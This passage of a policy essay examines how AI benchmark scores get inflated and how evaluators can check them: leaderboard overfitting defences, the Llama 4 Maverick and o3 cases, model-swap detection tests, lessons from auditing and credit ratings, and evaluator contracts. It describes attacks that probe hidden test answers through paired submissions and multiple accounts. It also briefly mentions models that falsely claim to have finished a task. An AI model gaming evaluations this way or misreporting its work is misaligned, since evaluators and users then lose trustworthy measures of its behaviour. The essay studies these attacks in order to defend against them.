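$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

while the Ladder's error is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first by 10 and the second by only 1.26. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log *k*/*n*), even if a team fixes all its submissions in advance. The Ladder limits what a team can learn from its scores, but it can't remove the luck in picking the best of several variants.

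The guarantee also requires a very large test. Zheng estimates that accuracy to within 10 percentage points takes about 1,000 questions, and accuracy to within one point takes about a million. Many AI benchmarks have only a few hundred questions. These figures are for the worst case, and entrants who aren't attacking the leaderboard should cause much less error. But a threshold large enough for a strong guarantee would hide most of the differences between leading models.

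Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets its threshold automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, only a few places in the top ten changed, so honest entrants would have lost little. Zheng found an attack on this version that does not work against a fixed threshold. If an attacker changes two answers at a time and both changes are correct, the score rises by 2/*n*. The standard error of this change is only √2/*n*, so the leaderboard displays the improvement and the attacker learns that both new answers are right.

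Both versions normally keep a separate record for each team, so they assume nobody uses several accounts. Zheng calculates that the bound on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. With Baidu's 30 accounts, the bound would roughly triple. A team that opened a new account for every attempt would get at least as much feedback as on an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest instead keeping one record for each place on the leaderboard, which does not require knowing who owns which account.

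Most AI leaderboards display scores on several tasks, which weakens the protection. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with entries that sent each question to one of two existing models. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard revealed each entry's task scores unless an earlier entry had done at least as well on every task.

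The attacks needed 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. At ImageNet's limit of two submissions a week, even 2,048 would take almost 20 years, so limiting attempts is a good defence when an evaluator has to give detailed feedback. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem, and they cite a review of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting.

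The Ladder is less useful on Arena, because new voters ask new questions and there is no fixed set of answers to reconstruct. The conversations themselves are the more valuable feedback there. The 2024 policy capped a lab's sample at 20% and gave labs early access only to data that LMSYS would later publish. In the 2026 versions, Arena states that it shares conversation data with labs that test unreleased models, but it gives no percentage and doesn't promise to release the same data to the public.

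### What strict rules cost

If an evaluator publishes every result, a lab that is unsure of its model may not enter at all, and selective submission would then replace selective reporting. Suppose a lab thinks its unfinished model has an even chance of doing badly. It might enter if it could withdraw, and the public would see the results if they were good. Under NIST's rules it might stay away, and the public would see no results.

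There is little evidence on how many AI labs would leave. The empty AITE tables aren't evidence either way, because the evaluation period only began in August 2026 and NIST planned to accept very few models in the first phase. The face recognition programme has kept its four-month limit since at least 2019, so strict rules can last. But face recognition developers often want government customers, who have reason to trust NIST. A large AI lab can reach its customers without any particular evaluator, or choose a more lenient one.

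Arena has room to be strict because it can test public models without the lab's agreement. A lab that boycotted private tests would lose early feedback and conversation data, but its released models could still appear on the leaderboard. Arena removes a model's entry if the lab shuts off access to the model within 30 days, but few labs would withdraw a product to escape a poor score. However, Arena also has a commercial reason to be lenient, because it sells evaluations to the same labs.

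Publishing results under a lab's name can also expose an unreleased product, but as with codenames, this concern mostly ends at launch. Publishing the total number of variants on launch day reveals very little about any one of them.

| Fault | Rule that addresses it | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| A lab tests many variants and shows only the best score | Publish the number tested | Does not cover tests inside the lab |
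| Luck inflates the winner's score | Limit variants per release, or count only fresh votes | Less choice for the lab, or a less precise score at launch |
| Bad results disappear | No withdrawal once the evaluator has the model | Unsure labs may not enter |
| Nobody can link a failure to a lab | Require real names, at the latest on release | May reveal abandoned projects |
| A lab tunes its model to hidden questions | Limit the rate of attempts and reveal only clear improvements | Slower, less detailed feedback for honest labs |
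| A lab uses affiliates to get extra attempts | Count by controlling company | Ownership can be hard to establish |
| Advertising overstates a result | Require a label on unverified results and restrict the use of rankings | Also restricts some accurate claims |

Arena's best first step is to publish how many variants each lab tests. It already has this number, and publishing it would not prevent any tests. A limit of three variants, which Singh and colleagues suggested, would do more to reduce the effect of luck. If a lab's variants are equally good and get 1,000 votes each, luck raises the best score by an average of about 22 points with 27 variants, but only about 9 with three. However, the limit would also stop a lab with ten different ideas from finding out which one people prefer. If Arena publishes the count and calculates the public score from fresh votes, labs can still test many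 variants without misleading readers.

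## Checking that the released model is the one that was tested

Publishing the number of variants and counting only fresh votes do little good if customers get a different model under the same name as the one that was tested. A lab can test one variant and release another. It can also test the released model with a special system prompt, or with far more computing per question than customers can buy. A model that performs at launch as it did in testing can still change later, when the lab updates it or a reseller switches to a cheaper copy.

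### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone could download, and claimed it had a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio". As evidence, Meta cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" in the launch text, which Willison copied in *Llama 4*. The claim therefore combined the public model's cost with a different model's score.

The score put Meta second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", so Meta had not hidden that this version was unusual. But many users assumed it was the public release, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, and they soon noticed that the model they could download didn't give the same expressive, emoji-filled answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that several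 testers also got markedly different results outside Arena, even with Meta's recommended system prompt.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 battles, in which Llama 4's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoji. In an 8 April statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also began testing the public version, which by 12 April ranked 32nd, below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Tech Edition, *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

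The Decoder cautioned that many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score, so 32nd place sounds worse than it was. Still, Arena's voters had ranked the two versions 30 places apart. New votes on the experimental version would not have revealed the mismatch, because people did prefer it. Arena's correction for length and formatting, called style control, lowered it only from second to fifth, so presentation was probably just part of its appeal.

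Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) points out that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one correctly. It adds that Meta gave no notice that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. The labelling is a reasonable defence of the Arena entry, but a weaker one of the launch announcement, where Meta used the score to promote the downloadable model.

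Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reports that he blamed the uneven quality on online services that were still adjusting their set-ups. Such faults may have lowered the public version's first rating, but they don't explain why Meta quoted the score of a separate version.

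LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving Meta to found a start-up, that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If he is right, the Arena entry was one case of a wider practice. The public evidence is strongest for Arena, where both versions are ranked.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI disclosed much more about its o3 model, but readers could still mistake one version's score for another's. In December 2024, it had ARC Prize, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI, test o3 before release. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the model in two configurations, with 6 and 1,024 samples per task. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested that version on the same 100 semi-private tasks.

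| Version | Tested | Configuration | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| Preview | December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% |
| Released o3 | April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3 | April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released o3 | April 2025 | High reasoning effort | None, too few answers |

The lower of the preview's scores was 76%, and chance cannot plausibly explain the 23-point gap between that and the released model's 53%. The released model returned no answer on seven tasks at medium effort, but solving all seven would have raised its score only to 60%.

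OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI said that customers could not buy as much computing per question as the preview had used, and that it had tuned the released version for chat and other products. Unlike the preview, the released version could handle images. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks but had not directly trained the released model on ARC-AGI. Because the models differed in so many ways, the scores don't show how much each difference mattered. They also don't show that the released model was worse at other work.

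The preview's higher score was also expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates the cost per task at about $27 with 6 samples and $4,560 with 1,024, based on the price OpenAI later charged for o3-pro. Only the cheaper run met the $10,000 limit for the public leaderboard. ARC Prize published both costs next to the scores and made cost a required part of its results. In April it added a notice to the December page that the released model was not the one it had tested. But the page's title still uses the product's name, "OpenAI o3", for the preview, and anyone who had only seen a headline in December would have had no reason to look for a correction.

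In the high-effort run, the released model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, which looks close to the preview's best score, but ARC Prize kept the figure off its leaderboard because the easier tasks tended to finish first.

### What Arena requires now

Arena requires written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical when it publishes a score shortly before a model's general release. If the released version differs, Arena removes the entry until it can evaluate that version. Under this rule and the requirement of 30 days' access, Meta would have had to release the experimental Maverick or lose second place.

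The policy does not require this confirmation when a lab tests a model under a codename and releases it later. Arena only labels the score preliminary. If Arena keeps the votes from the private test and the lab changed the model before release, the rating averages the results of two different models.

Arena does not explain in its policy how it would discover that two versions differ, and it does not require labs to report updates they make after launch. A lab caught giving a false confirmation would be embarrassed, but catching it requires someone to check whether the versions match.

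### Testing again as an ordinary customer

The most direct check is to repeat the test on the public version, as LMArena and ARC Prize did. Epoch AI has done this for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, a gap smaller than the standard error of 2.6 points. A retest of that precision is good at catching large mismatches but would usually miss a difference of two or three points, because a gap has to reach about five points to be statistically significant.

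A lab that recognises the evaluator's account could send its requests to a better model or give them more computing power. An evaluator can guard against this by buying access under an ordinary customer's name. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes a mixture of anonymous accounts, accounts with credits, and access that companies provide for benchmarking. If a model did better through access the company provided than through an anonymous account, the evaluator would have good reason to investigate.

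In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) checked Claude Opus 4.6 on seven reseller platforms that sold access at two price levels. The cheaper version gave answers inconsistent with the official model on five platforms, and the more expensive version did so on only one. A test through one account may therefore not describe what other customers get, though this is not evidence that labs treat evaluators specially.

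When a model's weights are public, the evaluator can run the official copy itself and compare other versions against it. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this to check companies that host open-weight models, and publishes the complete commands for running its own copy so that others can repeat the comparison.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Two models can get the same score while giving different answers, so a statistical test that compares their answers can reveal a switch that a benchmark would miss. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test, which needs only text, in *Model Equality Testing*. In their standard set-up, the test works as follows.

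1. Choose 25 prompts. Collect an average of 10 answers to each from the reference model and 10 from the service under test, about 250 from each side, with the same settings.
2. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Do this for pairs within each set and for pairs across the two sets.
3. Add the average count within the reference set to the average within the service's set, and subtract twice the average across the sets.
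4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and repeat the calculation. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, conclude that the models differ.

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different sets match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. If both sets came from one model, answers would match about as often across sets as within them, and the distance would be about zero.

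At the 5% threshold, the test wrongly flags an identical model about one time in 20. Gao and colleagues found that it typically detected 77% of copies that they had compressed to save computing or watermarked with a hidden pattern. It caught nearly every swap between different models, but only about three-quarters of some swaps within the Llama family. It also detected just 42 steps of extra training more than half the time, which is the result that matters most for telling a lab's variants apart.

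The researchers then used a stricter 1% threshold to check 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11. No check cost more than a dollar. All of Together AI's services passed. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded that company. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the work before publication.

A model's answers can change even if nobody has switched the model. When Fang and colleagues varied the system prompt, the temperature and the documents attached to each question, the test raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials in which the model was unchanged. That error rate is far too high to support an accusation of fraud against a reseller. An evaluator checking a published score can use the same temperature both times. Some of the alarms would also be useful, because the evaluator would want to know if the lab had changed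 the system prompt.

Newer tests are designed to ignore harmless changes. Fang and colleagues ask a model obscure numerical questions and keep those it answers the same way each time, even if the answer is wrong. A different model is unlikely to make the same mistakes. This method works on models whose weights are secret, and one check of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67. But two variants of one model have mostly learned the same facts, so the method is probably better at catching a cheap substitute than a case like Maverick's.

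*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect services that swap models on only some requests. It uses the official weights to measure how unlikely each answer is, adjusts for the service's apparent temperature, and counts the answers that remain very unlikely.

| Test | What one check needs | What it detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 answers from each side | 77% of compressed or watermarked copies (median) | 5% by design, with the same settings |
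| Fang and colleagues | Between 105 and 681 questions, depending on the model | All 155 swaps to a model of similar or lower price | 0 of 16 |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 answers and the official weights | Swaps on 10% of requests, at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% for any of 26 honest services |

There were no false alarms in 16 trials, but by the Wilson interval that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Another 28 trials in September 2026 also produced no false alarms. Mei and colleagues had the most trouble detecting a substitute when it was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, they detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

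A released model could pass any of these tests and still differ from the one that was tested. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, warns that a pass means only that the test found no difference in the samples it examined.

To use such a test on a lab's own release, an evaluator needs answers from the model it scored. It should therefore collect and store a few hundred answers at the end of the private evaluation, while it still has access. After the launch, it can buy ordinary access and send the same prompts. If the answers differ, it should ask the lab why, since there may be a good explanation, such as new safety instructions.

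### Changes after launch

A match on launch day doesn't guarantee a match in later months. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that faults in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At the worst point, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The change was unintended, but a score from the previous month no longer described what those users were getting.

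Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way to detect such changes. At a temperature of zero, a model should always begin its answer to a given prompt with the same word, but on some prompts two words are almost tied and the model alternates between them. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days, usually with five such prompts and three answers to each per day, and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matches an entry in Together AI's public change log, where the company reported redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

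At those services' prices, checking one every hour would cost about 52 cents a year. The method does not work everywhere, since the researchers found suitable prompts at only about three-quarters of the services they tried. It also doesn't show whether a change made the model better, worse or neither, so an alarm is a reason to repeat the benchmark.

An earlier study, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models. A downloaded copy of such a model stays the same, but a company that hosts the model can change how it runs. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, told the researchers they could not share details about suspected changes.

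### What to publish with a score

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that differences in the set-up and in how evaluators reach a model make any two scores on the same benchmark hard to compare. Every published score should therefore carry at least four pieces of information:

- **The exact version.** "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct" identifies the public model, while "Llama 4 Maverick" could mean either version. If the public cannot use the tested version, the score needs to say so.
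- **The settings.** These include the system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, tools and limit on answer length, as well as the scoring rule. When Artificial Analysis began accepting a differently worded form of correct answer in April 2025, the score of Llama 4 Scout, Maverick's smaller sibling, rose from 36 to 43 although the model had not changed.
- **The computing used.** Readers need the number of attempts at each question and the cost per task.
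- **The date and the means of access.** The evaluator should give the day of the test and say whether it used the lab's private access, an ordinary account or its own copy of the weights. If it has checked since then that the model is unchanged, it can add that date too.

For the o3 preview, all of this fits in two sentences:

In December 2024, OpenAI gave ARC Prize access to o3 preview, an unreleased version of o3 trained on part of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The model scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, with 6 samples and a cost of about $27 per task.

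## Lessons from auditing and credit ratings on payment and publication

Even a full notice beside a score describes only one evaluator's test. A lab that dislikes the result may be able to take the same model to another evaluator and quote the new result instead. Accountants call seeking several opinions and using the most favorable one "opinion shopping". Regulators have tried to stop it in auditing and credit rating, where the company being examined usually pays the examiner.

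### When a company changes its auditor

A company listed on a US stock exchange must publish an outside accounting firm's opinion of its annual accounts, even if that opinion is bad. But the company can dismiss an auditor that seems likely to give a bad opinion. In 1988 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these companies, expanded its disclosure rules to expose such dismissals.

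A company now has four business days to report a change of auditor under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for news that cannot wait for the next regular report. It must disclose:

- whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it;
- whether the auditor gave an adverse or qualified opinion in either of the past two years;
- any disagreement in that period, about the accounts or the scope of the audit, that the auditor would have mentioned in its opinion if the two sides had not settled it;
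- whether the company, before hiring the new auditor, got its advice on how to treat a particular transaction or what opinion it might give.

The old auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account, and the company has to file the letter publicly. This requirement is the strongest part of the rule, because a company that denies a real disagreement can expect the auditor to contradict it. The rule still has a gap, since the company doesn't have to explain why it dismissed the auditor.

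Researchers have found it hard to tell whether opinion shopping works. Clive Lennox's *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) argues that the right test is whether a company is less likely to get a bad opinion from a new auditor than from its present one. Companies that switch auditors after a bad opinion often get another, but switching may still have improved their odds. For example, a struggling company might have an 80% chance of a bad opinion from its present auditor and a 60% chance from a new one.

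Lennox therefore used data on British companies to estimate what opinion each would have received if it had made the opposite choice. The companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often, which suggests that they shopped successfully, some by switching and others by staying. The evidence is indirect because it depends on a statistical model of opinions that no auditor gave. Because the data are British, they also don't show how well the American rule works.

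AI labs could voluntarily adopt a version of Item 4.01. When a lab releases a model, it would name any outside evaluator whose work on that model it had ended early or whose report it had decided not to use, and describe any disagreement about the methods or findings. The evaluator would have the right to publish a short reply. Labs change evaluators for good reasons, such as cost or a need for different expertise, and could give those reasons in the notice. A confidentiality agreement could prevent the evaluator from replying, so the two sides would have to agree on the right to reply before testing begins.

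### Shopping for a credit rating

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The borrower, or the bank that arranges the deal, usually pays for the rating. Before the financial crisis of 2008, a bank selling mortgage-backed securities could show a deal to several agencies, hear their preliminary views and hire only the agencies whose views it liked. The others earned little for their work, so agencies had a financial reason to be lenient in their preliminary views.

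In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three largest credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. They would charge for their first review of a mortgage deal whether or not the bank then hired them, and would disclose which deals they had reviewed. The fee reduced the pressure on agencies to please banks, and the disclosures let investors see which agencies a bank had approached but not hired.

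European Union law similarly requires a rating agency to publish information about every borrower or security submitted to it for an initial review or preliminary rating, even if the borrower never buys a final rating. The wording does not expressly require the agency to publish the preliminary grade. An investor may therefore learn that an agency reviewed a bond without learning what it concluded, but that is enough to prompt the investor to ask. Regulation 1060/2009 at first applied this duty to complex products such as mortgage-backed securities, and a 2013 amendment extended it to other kinds of debt. The amendment also requires anyone who seeks a rating for a complex product to get ratings from at least two agencies.

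The SEC proposed a stronger rule in October 2009. A company that used a credit rating to sell registered securities would have had to disclose any preliminary ratings from other agencies and any final ratings it had obtained but not used. The SEC never adopted the rule. In 2010 the Dodd–Frank Act, the main US reform after the crisis, increased the agencies' legal liability for ratings quoted in offering documents, so the agencies refused to let companies quote them there. That undercut the SEC's proposal, which relied on disclosure in the same documents. The Senate had also voted to have a board assign agencies to complex products, so that banks could not choose their own, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea.

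Studies of ratings from before the crisis disagree about how much harm shopping did. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, which is consistent with banks having hidden a second, worse rating. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found the opposite for collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts. Those with top ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those with a top rating from only one.

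Griffin and colleagues attribute this to what they call catering. When one agency's method gave a more generous result, its competitor tended to raise its own rating to match. A list of preliminary ratings exposes shopping because it reveals the opinions a client rejected, but it does not expose catering, because every agency on the list has already given the answer the client wanted. Similarly, a complete record of who tested an AI model would not show whether an evaluator had softened its method to keep a customer.

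### How honest evaluators can produce inflated ratings

Ratings shopping can mislead people even when no agency is biased. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed this with a mathematical model of the ratings market in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). Each agency makes an honest estimate of an asset's quality, with some random error. The seller sees the estimates and can choose to publish only the most favourable one. Agencies nearly agree on simple assets, so the seller gains little by shopping. Their estimates differ more for complex assets, and the highest is likely to be well above the asset's true quality.

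The formula for best-of-N selection roughly estimates the size of this effect, where N is now the number of evaluators and σ is the independent error in each evaluator's score.

| Evaluators the lab tries | Average excess if their errors are 1 point | Average excess if their errors are 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 0.8 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 5.8 points |

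Unlike choosing among model variants, which can at least give users a better model, choosing among evaluators doesn't benefit users, because the model is the same each time and any gain in its score is entirely error.

Different evaluators probably agree closely on a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. They have much more room to disagree about whether a model could help somebody break into a power station, since the result depends on the tools they give the model, how long they let it work and what they count as success. By this reasoning, developers should be most tempted to shop for evaluators when the test is for safety, where the lowest score is the most favorable to them.

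Skreta and Veldkamp's result depends on investors taking published ratings at face value. Investors who understood what sellers were doing would discount the ratings. In the model, competition makes the problem worse because each new agency gives sellers another chance at a lucky rating. Many AI policy proposals call for more evaluators, which would add expertise but also make it easier for labs to shop for favorable results, unless labs or evaluators disclosed every engagement.

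The other remedy in the model is for investors to pay for ratings. This removes the bias, but each investor may wait for someone else to buy the information, and if they all wait, nobody buys it. A company choosing between AI models has the same reason to wait for free results. Leaderboards have therefore looked for other sources of money, including the labs.

### Arena's customers

Arena launched its paid evaluation service in September 2025. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that the company's annualised revenue had passed $100 million within eight months of the launch. Constantin (2026) reported the figure on 29 June in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, adding that, according to Angelopoulos, the income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. Investors put $200 million into Arena in October at a valuation of $3.1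 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

Arena sells to AI labs and also ranks their models in public. When it launched its paid service, it addressed this conflict in LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, promising to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest" and to keep the leaderboard free to read. Arena's April 2026 policy includes no fee among its conditions for listing a public model. A lab can therefore appear on the leaderboard without being a customer, and it cannot stop a test of a public model by threatening to withdraw its business.

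This is a better position than credit rating agencies were in before 2008. Arena's ratings also come from millions of votes by people the labs do not pay, so it would be hard for an employee to raise one customer's score quietly. The greater risk is in the rules. Arena decides how many variants a lab can test, how often each model appears in battles, how much data to share and what to publish about private tests. Each of these choices can favour large customers as a group, even if Arena applies them equally to all labs.

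Arena's revenue model adds to the concern. If private tests count towards a lab's bill, a limit on variants would reduce Arena's income. A customer who pays by use can also cut spending without waiting for a contract to end. None of this shows that revenue has influenced the policy, and Arena allowed private tests well before it had anything to sell.

In October, Arena gave itself more room for judgement by adding an alignment leaderboard, which assesses whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. In the first results, several OpenAI models were near the top, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth, IT之家 reports. Somebody has to decide what counts as a false claim and how much it should weigh against the other faults, and a different choice could change the order. Arena described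 its role as that of a neutral third party, which readers will find easier to believe if they know which of the ranked labs are customers.

Two rules from finance would help here:

- **Name the largest customers.** EU law requires a rating agency to publish the name of any rated company or related party that provides more than 5% of its annual revenue. At Arena's June rate the threshold would be $5 million a year. Arena could publish such a list without revealing its prices or which unreleased models it has tested.
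- **Separate testing from advice.** In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year, and in 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Arena's paid service is meant to help labs improve the models that it ranks. A complete ban would take away most of the income that supports the free leaderboard, but Arena could put the staff who set the leaderboard's rules under separate managers, with pay that doesn't depend on sales.

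### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

A lab can also pay for the test itself, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Epoch AI introduced the mathematics benchmark in November 2024, when leading models could solve less than 2% of its problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had supported the work until around that date, in a revised version of its paper.

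Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role. After critics raised the matter online in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that the organisation had made a mistake. The contract had required secrecy, and Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them.

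There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but the late disclosure still did harm. People who read about the 25% score in December could not take the company's access into account, and some contributors might have declined to write problems if they had known that one lab had commissioned the benchmark.

Epoch AI then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025). OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI also promised to be more open about funding and access, and has since published a conflict-of-interest statement with the benchmark.

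Comparing scores on the set of 50 with scores on the other 250 problems may reveal signs of an unfair advantage, since a model trained on the solutions should do better on the 250. But the comparison could easily miss a small advantage. For a model that solves a quarter of each group, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 percentage points, so the gap would have to be at least about 13 points to be statistically significant.

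When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version, which scored about 10%. This is not good evidence of misuse either, because Epoch AI used a newer set of problems and the released o3 was not the version that got the December score, as was also the case with ARC-AGI.

Few organisations other than AI labs have both the money and a reason to pay for hundreds of research-level problems. OpenAI's sponsorship would have caused much less trouble if Epoch AI had announced it in November and listed what OpenAI could see. An evaluator should therefore refuse any contract that hides the sponsor from the people who do the work or read the results.

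### Contracts with safety evaluators

The public knows less about the arrangements for safety tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that labs usually give outsiders non-public access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms are rarely visible. Labs can substantially influence when such a test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes about it.

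A lab can therefore get a more favorable result without changing evaluators, by allowing less time for testing. Apollo Research, a safety evaluator, and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Other evaluators have had more than 20 working days. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 50 attempts on average. An evaluator with time for 20 attempts has a 67% chance of missing this ability, compared with 2% for an evaluator with time for 200. Labs also have an ordinary reason to keep tests short, because each week of testing can delay a release and takes up the lab's staff time.

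The depth of access also matters. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send questions and read the answers. At the next, they can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to different words. At the highest, they can examine everything and retrain the model. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to overlook a dangerous ability, but it also increases the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage this risk with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

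The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes how its members use outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose an auditing system that would give assessors much more independence.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides when and how deeply to test? | The lab | Standard terms, with freedom for the auditor to change the scope as problems emerge |
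| How much do outsiders learn? | The minimum information necessary | As much non-public information as the level of assurance requires, including staff interviews |
| Who chooses the methods? | The lab when assessors check its own tests, and the assessors in open-ended ones | The auditor |
| Who pays? | The industry still needs sustainable funding models | Auditors disclose their financial ties, and the field explores alternatives to payment by the lab |
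| Who sees the result? | The industry still needs agreed ways to share findings | The public gets a summary or redacted report, while the lab's board and sometimes regulators get the full one |

Each side has an interest in its own version. The Forum represents the companies under test. Many of the people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that could sell or conduct the audits, including Apollo Research, METR and UL Solutions, though the paper states that not every author endorses every claim. The documents also differ in aim, as the Forum set out to describe current practice and left broader auditing aside.

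Neither document gives an evaluator a clear right to publish against a lab's wishes. Brundage and colleagues come closer, as they would let companies correct factual errors but not exert "undue influence on conclusions". They also want standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening Our Safety Ecosystem with External Testing* (2025), the company offers assessors payment or free use of its models and never makes payment depend on the result. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews their drafts before publication for confidential information and factual accuracy. The payment rule is a good one, but it doesn't remove the pressure on an evaluator that hopes for another contract. Readers also can't tell what a review has changed unless the evaluator can mark where text was cut.

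In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR warned readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR added that no other report on its website had needed such approval. METR did not take payment from labs for its evaluations, so an evaluator can be financially independent and still need a lab's permission to publish.

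Once a model is public, an evaluator can often repeat its tests through an ordinary account and publish the new results without permission. It would lose whatever depended on special access, such as tests of a version without safety filters, and those may be the most important findings. A better solution is to settle publication in the contract, before anybody knows the results:

1. The evaluator may publish its report a fixed time after the test ends, for example 30 days.
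2. The lab may correct errors of fact and ask for the removal of trade secrets or dangerous details, but it may not change the conclusions.
3. The report shows where the evaluator removed something and gives the general reason.
4. If the two sides still disagree, each publishes a short statement.
5. The report states who paid, how long the evaluator had, what access it received and whether the lab approved the text.

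A lab might respond by giving evaluators less access, sometimes with good reason, since a detailed account of a weakness could help attackers before the lab has fixed it. In such cases, the evaluator could agree to delay publication longer, provided the contract sets a final date.

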